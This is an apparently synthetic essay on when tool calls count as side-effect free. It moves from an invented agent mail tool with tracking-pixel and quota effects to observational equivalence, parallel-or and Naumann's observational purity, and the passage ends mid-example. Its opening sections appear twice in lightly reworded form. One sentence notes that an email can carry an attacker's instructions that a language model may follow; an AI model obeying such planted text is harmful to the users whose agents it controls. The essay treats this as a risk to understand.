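# When a Tool Call Has No Side Effects: Observers, Noninterference and Observational Purity

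## What does it mean to say that an operation has no side effect?

An operation is anything a program can carry out as one step, such as adding two numbers, saving a file or fetching a message. Many operations give a result, called the return value, back to whatever requested them. A side effect is any other difference the operation makes. Most side effects change the system's state, which is everything the system stores at a given moment and may use later, such as the contents of memory, the files on a disk or a counter on a server. Other side effects occur outside the system, as when a program sends a message.

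Read literally, this definition leaves almost nothing free of side effects, since even an addition uses a little time and electricity. Programmers still call operations side-effect free, and they are mostly right, because they have in mind someone who will never notice the remaining effects. *Allowing State Changes in Specifications* (Barnett, Naumann and colleagues, 2006) explicitly counts only the effects that other code in Java or C# could detect, and ignores memory usage and power consumption. Its aim was to let programmers call ordinary functions inside the checks that describe what a program should do. An observer is whoever or whatever could notice an effect. An exact description of an observer lists the parts of the state and output it can see and the actions it can take to find out more.

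### A mail tool with five side effects

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next. The model only produces text. To read a file or send a message, it writes a request, known as a tool call, that names an operation and gives the arguments. A program around the model runs the operation and adds the return value to the text that the model reads next. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used interface through which one party supplies tools to another party's agent. Google, for instance, runs an MCP server for Gmail. Google's *MCP Reference* lists tools that search threads, create drafts and add labels, and its *MCP Tools Reference* describes another, `get_message`, which takes a message's identifier and returns the message's subject, sender, date, body and labels.

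A simpler, invented tool of the same name, `get_message(id)`, returns only the body of a message, but calling it has five other effects.

| What changes | Before the call | After the call |
|---|---|---|
| Cache (a copy kept close by for faster reading) | empty | holds the message |
| "Read" flag on the message | off | on |
| Access log | no line for this call | one line more |
| Request quota | 100 | 99 |
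| Requests for a remote image, at the sender's server | none | one |

Many mail programs access mailboxes through the Internet Message Access Protocol, whose current version is defined in *RFC 9051*. Fetching the text of a message with `BODY[]` also sets the flag `\Seen`, even though the program didn't request it. `BODY.PEEK[]` fetches the same text without setting the flag. This side effect is the only difference between the two commands, and it was important enough to justify having both.

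Senders can put an invisible image into a message and keep the image file on their own server. When a mail program displays the message, it requests the file, and the request reveals to the sender whether, when and on which device someone opened the message, according to the law firm BCLP's *Tracking pixels in emails* (2026). Princeton CITP's *I never signed up for this! Privacy implications of email tracking* describes a study from about 2018 in which Steven Englehardt and two colleagues collected 12,618 emails from 902 senders and simulated a user opening each one. They found at least one tracker in 70% of the emails, though the share today may well differ. In April 2026 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, published a recommendation under which senders need the recipient's consent, with some exceptions. Darmon and Poilvé (2026) presented it for the authority in *Recommandation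 relative aux pixels de suivi dans les courriers électroniques* and described these images as barely visible mechanisms that collect data without people's knowledge. A tool that only returns the text of a message need not load any image. The invented `get_message` displays the message internally before it returns the body, as a graphical mail program would, so it requests the image.

### The deletion test

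Two observers are enough to show the problem. The caller, here the agent, sees the values its calls return but can't time the calls, so it doesn't notice that a cached message arrives faster. The sender sees the image requests that reach its server.

Suppose the agent calls `get_message(17)` and then `get_message(18)`. A second history starts from the same state but omits the first call. The body of message 18 is the same in both, so the caller sees no difference. But the sender of message 17 receives a request on its server only in the first history.

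The comparison generalises into what can be called the deletion test: remove the operation from the history and check whether the observer's view changes. The operation has no side effect for that observer if

view(history with the call) = view(history without it).

A slightly longer version makes the conditions explicit. Let *c* be the call, *h* whatever happened before it and *k* whatever happened after it, and let view_O(…) be everything that observer O sees over a whole history. Then *c* has no side effect for O if, for every possible *h* and *k*,

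view_O(*h*, *c*, *k*) = view_O(*h*, *k*).

The view on the left excludes the value that *c* returns, as does the definition of a side effect. If the view included it, every call that returns anything would fail the test for its caller. The later operations *k* also stay fixed. A real agent may act differently after reading message 17, but the test ignores that influence because it comes through the return value.

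The definition has to cover every possible *h* and *k* because some effects show up only after many calls. With 100 requests left in its quota, the agent can call `get_message(17)` and then read 99 other messages. If it tries to read 100 others, the last call fails, whereas it would have succeeded had the agent never read message 17. A caller who sees only return values therefore notices no effect until the quota runs out, and a test on short histories would miss it.

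Earlier work has also compared an operation with its absence. Barnett and colleagues required that a check which calls a function be equivalent to `skip`, the statement that does nothing, inside any larger program. Replacing a statement with `skip` amounts to deleting it. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, applied a practical version of this comparison to agents. They built a simulated office with a calendar, a mailbox and a task list, and wrote deliberately wasteful plans for tasks in it. Their optimizer dropped reads it judged unnecessary, merged some other calls, and accepted a shortened plan only if a replay reached the same final state with no new errors. On their test tasks, the optimizer cut the wasteful plans from an average of 4.52 calls to 2.11, the average for the best plans. The observer in their replay sees the final state of the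 simulated office and the error messages. If a read had alerted a sender, the optimizer could have detected this only if the simulation recorded the alert.

An operation can also pass the test while the effect still takes place. According to Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy* (2025), its Mail app can download remote images in the background whether or not the user engages with the message. If that works, the sender's server receives a request in both histories because the request no longer depends on the opening, so deleting the opening changes nothing the sender sees. Cardwell disputes this in *Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" Doesn't Work*. He tried the feature on two iPhones and reports that the images loaded only when he opened the message. If so, the sender can tell the two histories apart. But he is one tester with one kind of mail account, and he wonders whether the account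 type is to blame, so his post gives reason to doubt Apple's claim but does not refute it.

### Why the observer needs a name

"No side effect" has no fixed meaning until we specify an observer. If the observer sees everything, including the list of operations performed so far, then every operation has a side effect, even one that does nothing, because deleting the call makes the list one entry shorter. A tool that wipes the whole mailbox counts as having no side effect if the observer sees nothing, since the observer's view is the same with or without the call.

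Useful observers lie between these extremes, and some of them can be ranked by how much they see. Suppose everything O sees can be worked out from what P sees. Then any operation that has no side effect for P also has none for O, because two histories that look the same to P must look the same to O. The converse does not hold. For example, a `get_message` call that changes the "read" flag may have no side effect for a caller that can't see the flag, but it has one for a caller that can.

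The caller can get that extra look through the return value. Google's documented Gmail tool returns a message's labels, which can include `UNREAD`. If a tool with that output cleared the label whenever it fetched a message, a caller who fetched a message twice would see the label the first time but not the second. So "the caller sees return values" is an incomplete description unless we also specify what those values contain.

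The caller and the sender, however, cannot be ranked. The caller has no access to the sender's server and the sender has no access to the bodies that the tool returns, so a pass for one is no evidence about the other. Kovalenko and Redchych faced a similar problem when they sorted their tools into four kinds: pure, read, write and destructive. Sending an email is a mild change to the mailbox, which only gains a message, but they classed it as destructive because the recipients have read it and nobody can take that back. They in effect chose the recipients as the observer. I can think of no neutral way to make such a classification, because leaving the recipients out would also have been a choice.

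## What does it mean to say that an operation has no side effect?

In computing, an operation is anything a program can carry out as one step, such as adding two numbers, saving a file or fetching a message. Many operations give the requester a result, called the return value. A side effect is any other difference the operation makes. Most side effects are changes to a system's state, which is everything the system stores at a given moment and may use later, such as the contents of memory, the files on a disk or a counter on a server. Other side effects reach outside the system, as when a program sends a message.

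Read literally, this definition leaves almost nothing free of side effects, since even an addition uses a little time and electricity. Programmers who call an operation side-effect free are still mostly right, because they have in mind an observer who will never notice the remaining effects. An observer is whoever or whatever could notice an effect. Barnett, Naumann and colleagues made their choice of observer explicit in *Allowing State Changes in Specifications* (2006). They wanted programmers to be able to call ordinary functions inside the checks that describe what a program should do. They counted only the effects that calling code in Java or C# could detect, and ignored memory usage and power consumption. An exact description of an observer lists the parts of the state and output it can see and the actions it can take to find out more.

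### A mail tool with five side effects

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next. The model only produces text, so to read a file or send a message, it writes a request, known as a tool call, that names an operation and gives its arguments. A program around the model runs the operation and adds the return value to the text that the model reads next. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used interface that lets one party supply tools to another party's agent. Google runs an MCP server for Gmail, for instance, and Google's *MCP Reference* lists tools on it that search threads, create drafts and add labels. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* describes another, `get_message`, which takes a message's identifier and returns the message's subject, sender, date, body and labels.

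A simpler, invented tool of the same name, `get_message(id)`, returns only the body of a message, but calling it makes five other differences.

| What changes | Before the call | After the call |
|---|---|---|
| Cache (a copy kept close by for faster reading) | empty | holds the message |
| "Read" flag on the message | off | on |
| Access log | no line for this call | one line more |
| Request quota | 100 | 99 |
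| Requests for a remote image, at the sender's server | none | one |

Fetching an email is an everyday operation that can have a side effect. Many mail programs reach the mailbox through the Internet Message Access Protocol, which the RFC Editor's *RFC 9051* sets out. A program that fetches the text of a message with `BODY[]` also sets the flag `\Seen`, whether or not that was intended. The designers evidently thought this side effect mattered enough to provide a second form, `BODY.PEEK[]`, which fetches the same text without setting the flag.

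Senders can put an invisible remote image into a message and keep the image file on their own server. When a mail program displays the message, it requests the file, and from that request the sender learns whether, when and from which device someone opened the message. *Tracking pixels in emails* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, explains this practice. In Princeton CITP's *I never signed up for this! Privacy implications of email tracking*, Steven Englehardt describes a study in which he and two colleagues collected 12,618 emails from 902 senders, simulated a user opening each one, and found at least one tracker in 70% of them. That work dates from about 2018, so the share today may well differ.

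In April 2026 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, published a recommendation under which senders generally need the recipient's consent to use tracking pixels in email, with some exceptions. Darmon and Poilvé (2026), in *Recommandation relative aux pixels de suivi dans les courriers électroniques*, described these images as barely visible mechanisms that collect data without people's knowledge. A tool that only returns the text of a message doesn't need to load any images. But the hypothetical `get_message` renders the message internally before it returns the body, as a graphical mail program would, so it requests the tracking pixel.

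### The deletion test

Two observers are enough to show the problem. The caller, here the agent, sees the values its calls return but cannot time the calls, so it cannot tell that a cached message arrives faster. The sender sees the image requests that reach its server.

Suppose the agent calls `get_message(17)` and then `get_message(18)`, and we rerun this history from the same starting state without the first call. The body of message 18 is the same in both histories, so the caller observes no difference. But the server of message 17's sender receives a request only in the first history.

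The general form of this comparison is the deletion test: remove the operation from the history and check whether the observer's view changes. The operation has no side effect for that observer if

view(history with the call) = view(history without it).

A longer version makes the conditions explicit. Let *c* be the call, *h* whatever happened before it and *k* whatever happened after it, and let view_O(…) be everything that observer O sees over a whole history. Then *c* has no side effect for O if, for every possible *h* and *k*,

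view_O(*h*, *c*, *k*) = view_O(*h*, *k*).

The view on the left excludes the value that *c* returns. The definition of a side effect already excludes this value, and including it would make every call that returns anything fail the test for its caller. The later operations *k* stay fixed. A real agent may read message 17 and then do something it would not otherwise have done, but that influence comes through the return value, so the test does not count it.

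The quota shows why the words "for every possible *h* and *k*" matter. With 100 requests available, the agent can call `get_message(17)` and then read 99 other messages. If it tries to read 100 others, the last call fails, though it would have succeeded if the agent had never read message 17. A caller who sees only return values can't detect this effect until the quota runs out, so someone who tried only short histories would miss it.

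Barnett and colleagues compared an operation with its absence. They required that a check which calls a function be equivalent to `skip`, the statement that does nothing, inside any larger program. Replacing a statement with `skip` amounts to deleting it. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, applied a practical version of this comparison to agents. They built a simulated office with a calendar, a mailbox and a task list, and generated plans that reached the goal with more calls than necessary. Their optimizer dropped needless reads, merged some other calls, and kept a shortened plan only if a replay reached the same final state with no new errors. On their test tasks, the wasteful plans averaged 4.52 calls and the best plans 2.11, and the optimizer closed that gap completely. The observer in such a replay sees the final state of the simulated office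 and the error messages. If a read had alerted a sender, the replay would have shown this only if the simulation recorded the alert.

An operation can also pass the test while the effect still takes place. According to Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy* (2025), its Mail app can download remote images in the background whether or not the user engages with the message. If that works, the sender's server receives a request in both histories, so deleting the opening changes nothing the sender sees. Cardwell disputes this in *Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" Doesn't Work*. He tried the feature on two iPhones and reports that the images loaded only when he opened the message, which would let the sender tell the two histories apart. He is one tester with one kind of mail account, and he wonders whether the account type is to blame, so his post gives reason to doubt Apple's claim but doesn't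 refute it.

### Why the observer needs a name

"No side effect" has no fixed meaning until we specify an observer. If the observer sees everything, including the list of operations performed so far, then every operation has a side effect, even one that does nothing, because deleting the call makes the list one entry shorter. An observer who sees nothing has the same view of every history, so the two sides of the equation always match, and even a tool that wipes the whole mailbox counts as having no side effect.

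Useful observers lie between these extremes, and some see strictly more than others. If observer O's view can be worked out from observer P's, then any operation that has no side effect for P also has none for O, because two histories that look the same to P must look the same to O. The reverse does not always hold. For example, a call to `get_message` may have no side effect for a caller who cannot see the "read" flag, but have one for a caller who can.

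The return value itself can reveal a side effect. Google's documented Gmail tool returns a message's labels, which can include `UNREAD`. If a tool with that output cleared the label whenever it fetched a message, a caller who fetched an unread message twice would see the label the first time but not the second. So a description of what the caller can observe has to specify what the return values contain.

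The caller can't see the sender's server and the sender can't see what the tool returns, so neither can work out the other's view, and a pass for one is no evidence about the other. Kovalenko and Redchych faced a similar choice when they sorted their tools into pure, read, write and destructive. They classed sending an email as destructive because the recipients have read it, which in effect made the recipients the observer. Someone who looks only at the mailbox would see a mild change, the addition of one message.

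### No effect, same answer, safe to run

People who call an operation harmless may mean that it has no effect, that it gives the same answer every time, or that it is safe to run. These claims are independent of one another.

A tool that reports the time has no effect on its caller's later results, yet its answer keeps changing. `get_message(17)` does the opposite. It returns the same text on every successful call, because the body of an old message never changes, but each call uses up quota. Programmers usually reserve the word "pure" for functions that have no effect and also give the same answer for the same arguments, though looser notions of purity exist. The two properties are easy to confuse. Kovalenko and Redchych define a pure tool as one that computes its result from its arguments alone, but one of their examples is a tool that returns the current date. This may be harmless in a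 simulated office, but elsewhere a program that relied on the label could keep using yesterday's date after midnight.

Safety is a different claim because it involves a judgement about harm, which the deletion test does not. A line in an access log is a side effect, but most administrators would want it. A read that leaves every stored byte unchanged can still do damage, since the reader now has the information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of agents and filesystems, counts a leaked credential, such as a password or key, among the effects that nobody can reverse. A message can also contain an attacker's instructions, which a language model may follow after reading it. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog concluded that a tool such as `search_emails` is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, because the risk depends on which other tools the agent has.

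For an agent, these distinctions can determine which calls run before a person reviews them. The Model Context Protocol post says a client might, for example, skip the confirmation dialog for a tool whose supplier labels it read-only, or retry after a failure if the tool is labelled safe to repeat. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a design in which "read" tools have no side effects and may run speculatively, before anyone knows whether the agent needs the result, while "commit" tools always require a preview. A wrong label can therefore lead to an unapproved or repeated action. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists missing and duplicated effects among the results of retries, speculative execution and partial failures. In the experiments in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), agents that simply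 retried after an ambiguous failure often repeated actions that had already succeeded, and checking the external state first reduced the problem. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live* (2026) includes a written rule that agents should make this check before repeating an action that creates, sends, charges or deploys something. That rule would not cover `get_message`, which looks like a read, even though a retry lowers the quota again and may send the sender a second signal.

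## When are two programs the same to an observer?

The deletion test compares two histories, one with a call and one without it. Deleting the call from source code requires a slightly different comparison, because the same line may run once, many times or never, depending on the code around it. The programmer needs to know whether the edit could ever change how the rest of the program behaves. The same question arises when a compiler replaces a slow fragment with a faster one, or when a library author rewrites a function that other people's programs use.

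Programming-language theory answers this with observational equivalence, also known as contextual equivalence. A context is a program with a hole in it, and C[M] stands for the complete program that results from putting the fragment M into the hole of the context C. Then

M ≈ N if, for every allowed context C, C[M] and C[N] give the same basic observation.

The basic observation is a simple fact that anyone running the program can check, such as whether it stops or which number it prints. This is enough because a context can turn finer differences between programs into a difference in that fact. For example, a context can test whether two functions differ at 7 by applying the function in its hole to 7 and printing the result. Dreyer, Neis and Birkedal (2012), in *The impact of higher-order state and control effects on local relational reasoning*, observe only whether a program stops. This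 still distinguishes programs that print different numbers, because if C[M] gives 0 and C[N] gives 1, a slightly larger context can stop on 0 and loop forever on 1.

The idea of comparing programs by their behavior in every context is credited to Morris's *Lambda-Calculus Models of Programming Languages* (1968). The lambda-calculus is a minimal language in which programs consist almost entirely of functions, and running a program means rewriting an expression until no rule applies. The final expression is called its normal form. In Morris's terms, expression A extends expression B if, in every context where B leads to a normal form, A leads to the same one. Two expressions are equivalent if each extends the other.

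One of Morris's examples shows that whether two programs are equivalent depends on what the observer can see. The expression (λx.xx)(λx.xx) rewrites to itself forever. A second expression reduces to a function that ignores its argument and returns the original expression, so it never reaches a normal form either. Morris proved the two equivalent, but an observer who could see whether evaluation reaches a function would tell them apart, because only the second expression does.

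Banerjee and Naumann (2005), in *Ownership Confinement Ensures Representation Independence for Object-Oriented Programs*, make a similar choice in a Java-like language. They compare two versions of a class that holds a truth value. One version stores the value, and the other stores its negation and flips it back when it is read. Client programs can't distinguish the two versions if they can't read the private field or output the object directly, and if running time and compiled code size don't count as observations.

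### The set of contexts is the observer

In this definition, the basic observation is what the observer can see, and the allowed contexts are what it can do to find out more. A richer language keeps the old contexts and adds new ones, so it can distinguish fragments that were equal before, but it cannot make distinguishable fragments equal.

This causes problems for anyone who extends a language. Dreyer and colleagues mention Haskell's `seq`, which forces a program to evaluate something it would otherwise leave unevaluated. `seq` undermines some program transformations that would be correct without it, including one that compilers use to avoid building temporary lists. Mason and Talcott (1991), in *Equivalence in functional languages with effects*, contrast observational equivalence with simple systems of rewriting rules, whose equations still hold when the language grows. But such systems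 are too weak to prove many basic equivalences between programs with effects.

### Parallel-or

Plotkin (1977) studied a small language called PCF, which has numbers, truth values, conditionals, functions and recursion. A PCF program may run forever, and we write `loop` for an expression that does.

An ordinary "or" evaluates its left argument first, so it never answers if that argument loops, even when the right one is true. Parallel-or would work on both arguments at once and answer "true" as soon as either turned out true:

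por(true, loop) = true, por(loop, true) = true, por(false, false) = false.

No PCF program computes this function. PCF evaluates one thing at a time, so a function that needs its arguments must evaluate one of them first, and if that one loops, so does the function.

Two test functions, T₀ and T₁, each receive a function f and check the three equations above with f in place of por. If any check fails, the test loops forever. If all three succeed, T₀ returns 0 and T₁ returns 1.

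No PCF program reaches the point where the two tests differ. If f evaluates its left argument first, the second check loops, and if it evaluates its right argument first, the first check loops. If f ignores both arguments, it gives the same answer every time and can't pass both the first check and the third. So both tests loop on every f that can be written in PCF, and Plotkin proved that no PCF context separates them.

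Plotkin then added a conditional that can evaluate its parts in parallel. With it a programmer can write parallel-or, and a context that passes parallel-or to the test gets 0 from T₀ and 1 from T₁. The tests themselves have not changed, but the new observer can distinguish them, which the old one could not do. Plotkin notes that similar pairs exist in ALGOL 60, which, unlike the toy language PCF, people used in practice, if functions receive their arguments unevaluated.

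Plotkin mainly studied mathematical models of programs, which assign a function to each piece of code. The standard model of PCF contains parallel-or even though the language can't express it, so T₀ and T₁ are different in the model. A model is fully abstract if two pieces of code are equal in it exactly when they are observationally equivalent. Plotkin made the standard model fully abstract by extending the language. In *Fully abstract models of typed λ-calculi* (1977), Milner kept the language unchanged and proved that exactly one fully abstract model of PCF meets certain conditions.

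Fragments that are equal in the standard model are also observationally equivalent, so a proof of equality in the model justifies replacing one with the other. However, as Plotkin pointed out, a proof system based on the model may fail to prove an equivalence that does hold, such as the one between T₀ and T₁. This is because the model distinguishes some fragments that no PCF program can tell apart.

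### A hidden cell that an exception can expose

In PCF nothing changes in memory. Dreyer and colleagues studied languages with memory cells, and one of their examples bears directly on side effects. The first program creates a cell `x` and returns a function that uses it:

```
let x = ref 0 in
  fun f -> x := 0; f(); x := 1; f(); !x
```

Here `ref 0` creates a cell that holds 0, `:=` writes to it and `!x` reads it. The argument `f` is a callback, a function that the caller supplies. The second program has no cell:

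```
fun f -> f(); f(); 1
```

No code outside the first program can reach the cell directly. But it's not obvious that the last read gives 1, because `f` runs between the final write and the read, and `f` may call the whole function again, which sets the cell to 0.

In a language without jumps or exceptions, the nested call still does no harm. It has to finish before `f` can return, and it sets the cell back to 1 before it finishes. If the nested call never finishes, neither does the outer call, in either program. Dreyer and colleagues proved the two programs equivalent in this setting, even when other code can store functions in memory.

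The operator `call/cc`, known from Scheme, breaks the equivalence. It lets a program save the rest of the computation at some point and jump back there later. In the context Dreyer and colleagues give, the first run of `f` only sets a flag. The second run saves its return point, then calls the function again with a new callback. The nested call sets the cell to 0 and runs the new callback, which jumps straight to the saved point. The outer call resumes, reads the cell and returns 0. The program without a cell returns 1 in the same context.

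Few languages have `call/cc`, but exceptions are enough to distinguish the two versions. Dreyer and colleagues remark that a separating context is not hard to find in a language with exceptions. We can adapt the one above. On its second run, `f` calls the function again with a callback that immediately throws an exception, which `f` then catches. The nested call sets the cell to 0, and the exception stops it before it can set the cell to 1. So a programmer could not safely replace one version with the other in Java or Python, which both have exceptions.

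How much a language feature lets a context observe can depend on the language's other features. Dreyer and colleagues also compare two counters whose increment method runs a callback. The first runs the callback and then adds 1 to the stored number. The second reads the number, runs the callback and then stores the number it read plus 1. In both, a lock makes nested increments do nothing. A context can tell the counters apart only if it has `call/cc` and can store functions in memory, not just simple data such as numbers. It saves a jump point in memory during the first increment and returns to it during the second. The first counter then adds 1 to the current number and reaches 2, while the second adds 1 to the old number and stays at 1. Exceptions, which exposed the hidden cell, make no difference here.

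### Why the equivalence must be a congruence

An equivalence is a congruence if placing equivalent programs M and N in any larger program D gives equivalent programs D[M] and D[N]. Without this property, an equivalence doesn't justify replacing one part of a program with another. Suppose two commands are equivalent when they print the same output if run alone. Then `x := 0` is equivalent to `skip`, the command that does nothing, since neither prints anything. But if `x` holds 5 and the next line prints it, replacing `skip` with `x := 0` changes the output from 5 to 0.

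Observational equivalence is a congruence almost by definition, as Morris showed in a few lines. If M ≈ N, then D[M] ≈ D[N] for any context D. To separate D[M] from D[N], an observer would need a context C in which they behave differently. But C with D in its hole is itself a context for M and N, and because M ≈ N, they behave the same in it.

The argument works only if the combined context is also allowed, which is easy to forget when restricting the observer. Suppose someone allows only contexts that make at most 99 requests to the mail tool, whose quota is 100, because real sessions are short. An extra call to `get_message` with its result ignored is then equivalent to no call as far as the quota goes. But if each version is placed in a fragment that first reads another message, the fragments make two requests and one request respectively. A context that then makes 99 more requests exceeds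 the quota in the first case but not in the second. A programmer who trusted the restricted equivalence could add calls one at a time, each apparently harmless, until the program failed.

Many equivalences are congruences, including identity of program text, which permits no edits. Morris showed that, in the pure lambda-calculus, his equivalence includes every congruence that respects the rewriting rules, doesn't make everything equal, and never equates an expression that has a normal form with one that has none. An equivalence that allows more replacements than his must therefore give up one of these conditions.

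### How to prove something about every context

One context is enough to show that two programs differ, but a direct proof that they are equivalent would have to cover every context, and there are infinitely many. A context may copy the fragment, run it many times, store it for later or pass it a callback that nobody has written yet.

Some contexts are redundant. Mason and Talcott's main tool was a result showing that it is enough to replace the fragment's free variables by values, start from an arbitrary memory, and consider only contexts in which the fragment runs next. This eliminates contexts that put the fragment inside a function for later use. Lassen (1998) gave a new proof of such a theorem for a functional language. The remaining contexts are simpler, but there are still infinitely many.

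Logical relations replace the quantifier over contexts with a relation that follows the types of the language. Two numbers are related if they are equal. Two functions are related if they give related results whenever they receive related arguments. The proof that related programs are observationally equivalent has two parts:

1. Every construct of the language preserves the relation, so if M and N are related, then C[M] and C[N] are related too.
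2. If two complete programs are related and one stops, the other stops.

The designer of the relation checks each construct in the language once. After that, a proof about two particular programs need only show that they are related, with no further reasoning about contexts.

For programs with memory, the relation must also record what is true of hidden cells. If a function has a private cell that holds 1 and never changes it, recording that the cell always holds 1 is enough. The cell in the example above moves between 0 and 1, so Dreyer and colleagues describe it with a diagram of states and permitted moves. The move from 0 to 1 is public, which means that a call may have this overall effect. The move from 1 to 0 is private, which means that the function may make it during a call, but the call must not change the cell from 1 to 0 overall.

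The proof then follows the code. The function sets the cell to 0, using the private move if necessary. During the first callback, other code may call the function again, so the cell may hold 0 or 1 afterwards. The function then sets it to 1. During the second callback, other code can make only public moves, and none leads away from 1, so the final read gives 1. The call leaves the cell at 1 whatever value it started with, which is a permitted public effect.

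The diagram also shows why the two extra features matter. An exception during the first callback can end the call while the cell holds 0, even though it held 1 at the start, so the private move becomes the call's overall effect. With `call/cc`, a callback may never return normally, so the function can't be sure it will get to restore the cell.

Bisimulation is another way to avoid the quantifier. The prover proposes a relation between the states of two programs and checks that whenever one program takes a visible step, the other can match it and the resulting states are still related. For the two truth-value classes, the relation pairs a field with its negation. Reading gives the same answer from both objects, and writing leads to another such pair, so no sequence of reads and writes can tell them apart. In languages with functions and memory, the relation must also track what the observer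 has learned. Lassen's proof rules resemble a refinement called "bisimulation up to context", which lets a prover ignore surrounding code that both sides share.

With both methods, someone has to find the relation. Dreyer and colleagues proved that their logical relation covers every observational equivalence in their language, but a person still has to think of the right diagram for each example. Security also uses relations between two executions, as in noninterference, which compares what an observer sees in two runs.

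### An operation equivalent to `skip`

With these definitions, the claim that an operation *c* has no side effect becomes

ignore(*c*) ≈ `skip`,

where ignore(*c*) runs *c* and throws its return value away. This is the requirement that Barnett and colleagues placed on the functions called in program checks. The deletion test corresponds to contexts that run *h*, then the fragment in the hole, then *k*. Other contexts put the operation in a loop, in a branch or inside a callback.

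The formula requires more than leaving memory unchanged. An operation that sometimes runs forever is not equivalent to `skip`, because `skip` always finishes. An operation that sometimes throws an exception is not equivalent to `skip` either, if contexts can catch the exception. A read that changes no stored data but occasionally times out with an error therefore doesn't satisfy the formula.

The formula can also be more lenient. An operation that sets a shared flag and restores it before returning is equivalent to `skip` if nothing else can run while it runs. If the language has threads, a context can read the flag before the operation restores it, so the two are no longer equivalent.

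So far, the contexts have been code in the calling program. A sender who tracks an email with a remote image is outside that program, so to count her as an observer, we have to include the requests that reach her server in the basic observation. Then ignore(`get_message(17)`) differs from `skip` even with no surrounding code.

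## How can a method that writes to memory count as pure?

The statement `assert Q` checks a condition Q and stops the program if Q is false. Many teams test with these checks on and ship with them off, so a check that passes must not change how the rest of the program behaves. Naumann (2005), in *Observational Purity and Encapsulation*, gives an example of a condition that breaks this rule. It calls a method that returns whether the field `x.f` is positive but also sets the field to 0. If `x.f` starts out positive and the next line copies it into `y`, then `y` is 0 with the check on and positive with it off.

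Banning all writes would solve this, but it would exclude too many methods. Naumann lists Java's `String.equals` among the library methods that seem only to return a result but may also write to memory, for instance to cache that result. Cok and Leavens (2008) explain in *Extensions of the theory of observational purity* why `equals` is a particular problem for the Java Modeling Language (JML), a notation for specifying what Java programs should do. Specifications of lists and sets need `equals` because these collections use it to decide whether two elements are equal. But every Java class inherits `equals` along with its specification, so if that specification forbids writes, no class may override `equals` with a version that caches results.

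Barnett and colleagues describe the different compromises that tool designers had chosen. ESC/Java allowed no method calls in specifications, JML allowed only methods that were provably pure, and Eiffel discouraged side effects but did not prevent them.

### Weak purity allows new objects

A method is weakly pure if it may create new objects but changes no object that existed before. In symbols, if the method takes the program from state *s* to state *s*′, then

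*s*′ restricted to the objects of *s* = *s*.

A method can therefore build its answer as a new object, such as a string or a pair of numbers. The new object may point to old ones, but no old object may point to it, because that would require writing to the old object.

Naumann called this property strong purity in 2005, but the abstract of the 2007 journal version, *Observational purity and encapsulation*, uses "weakly pure", as do Barnett and colleagues. Up to version 1.6.5 of the verification tool KeY, `pure` meant that a method made no change at all to the heap, the part of memory that holds objects. Since version 2.0.0, it has meant weak purity.

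The aim is to show that

`assert Q` ≈ `skip`

for every weakly pure condition Q. The two final states need not be identical, because Q may leave new objects behind. But the assertion discards its answer once it has used it, and then no variable or old object leads to the new ones. They are garbage, which means that the program can't reach them. The garbage takes up space, so the program may also put later objects at different addresses. Naumann therefore ignores garbage and exact addresses. Two states match if there is a pairing of their reachable objects in which partners hold the same values and point to partners.

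The proof starts both statements from matching states. `skip` changes nothing. If Q is true, the assertion leaves every old object unchanged and every new object is garbage, so the final states also match. If Q is false, the assertion has no final state, so there is nothing to compare.

The relation ≈ is more lenient here than the observational equivalence of the previous section, under which an observer could see whether a program stops. Naumann compares only runs that finish, so even `assert false` counts as equivalent to `skip`. The result covers only checks that pass. Cok and Leavens object that failed checks matter too. JML's runtime checker throws an exception when an assertion is false, and a program could catch the exception and carry on. The side effect of an earlier check may also have made the assertion false, and a theory restricted to successful checks can't rule this out.

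The result also depends on what specifications may mention. Suppose a specification requires that at most one object of some class exist when a method returns. If the count includes garbage, a weakly pure check that creates a second object can violate the requirement. Naumann excludes such conditions because they depend on something that ordinary code in the program can't observe.

### A cache that code outside the class can't see

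Naumann's main example is a class D that multiplies a stored number `f` by an argument and remembers the latest product. In Java-like notation:

```
class D {
  private int f, arg, farg;

  Cell memoProd(int n) {
    Cell x = new Cell();
    if (n == 0) { x.val = 0; return x; }
    if (arg != n) { arg = n; farg = f * n; }
    x.val = farg;
    return x;
  }

  int get()       { return f; }
  void set(int v) { f = v; arg = 0; }
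}
```

A `Cell` is an object with one public number, `val`. The field `arg` holds the latest argument and `farg` holds the product. A 0 in `arg` marks an empty cache, which is safe because `memoProd` handles the argument 0 separately. Suppose `f` is 3 and the cache is empty.

| Step | Returned number | `f` | `arg` | `farg` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| `memoProd(4)` | 12 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
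| `memoProd(4)` again | 12 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| `set(5)` | | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| `memoProd(4)` | 20 | 5 | 4 | 20 |

`memoProd` isn't weakly pure, because its first call changes two fields of an existing object. But all three fields are private, so code outside D can't read them, and the caller gets 12 whether the number comes from the cache or from a new multiplication.

This works only if the other methods cooperate. If `set` didn't empty the cache, `memoProd(4)` would still return 12 after `set(5)`, when the right answer is 20. The methods of D have to maintain a cache invariant, a condition that holds before and after every call:

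if `arg` ≠ 0, then `farg` = `f` × `arg`.

An observationally pure method may change existing state, but only in ways that code outside its module (here the class) can't detect. Unlike weak purity, which is a property of a single method, observational purity depends on the whole class.

The difficulty is to define "can't detect". A natural first attempt, with which Naumann also begins, is to compare the fields that outside code can read. Write M ≈_out N if M and N, started in states that look alike from outside D, always end in states that look alike from outside D. Since `memoProd` changes only private fields, for any object `d` of class D,

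`assert d.memoProd(4).val > 0` ≈_out `skip`.

### How one extra method exposes the cache

Now add a method `leak()` to D that returns `arg`. Start again with `f` = 3 and an empty cache, and put each of the two statements in front of a call to `leak()`:

| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| `assert d.memoProd(4).val > 0; d.leak()` | 4 |
| `skip; d.leak()` | 0 |

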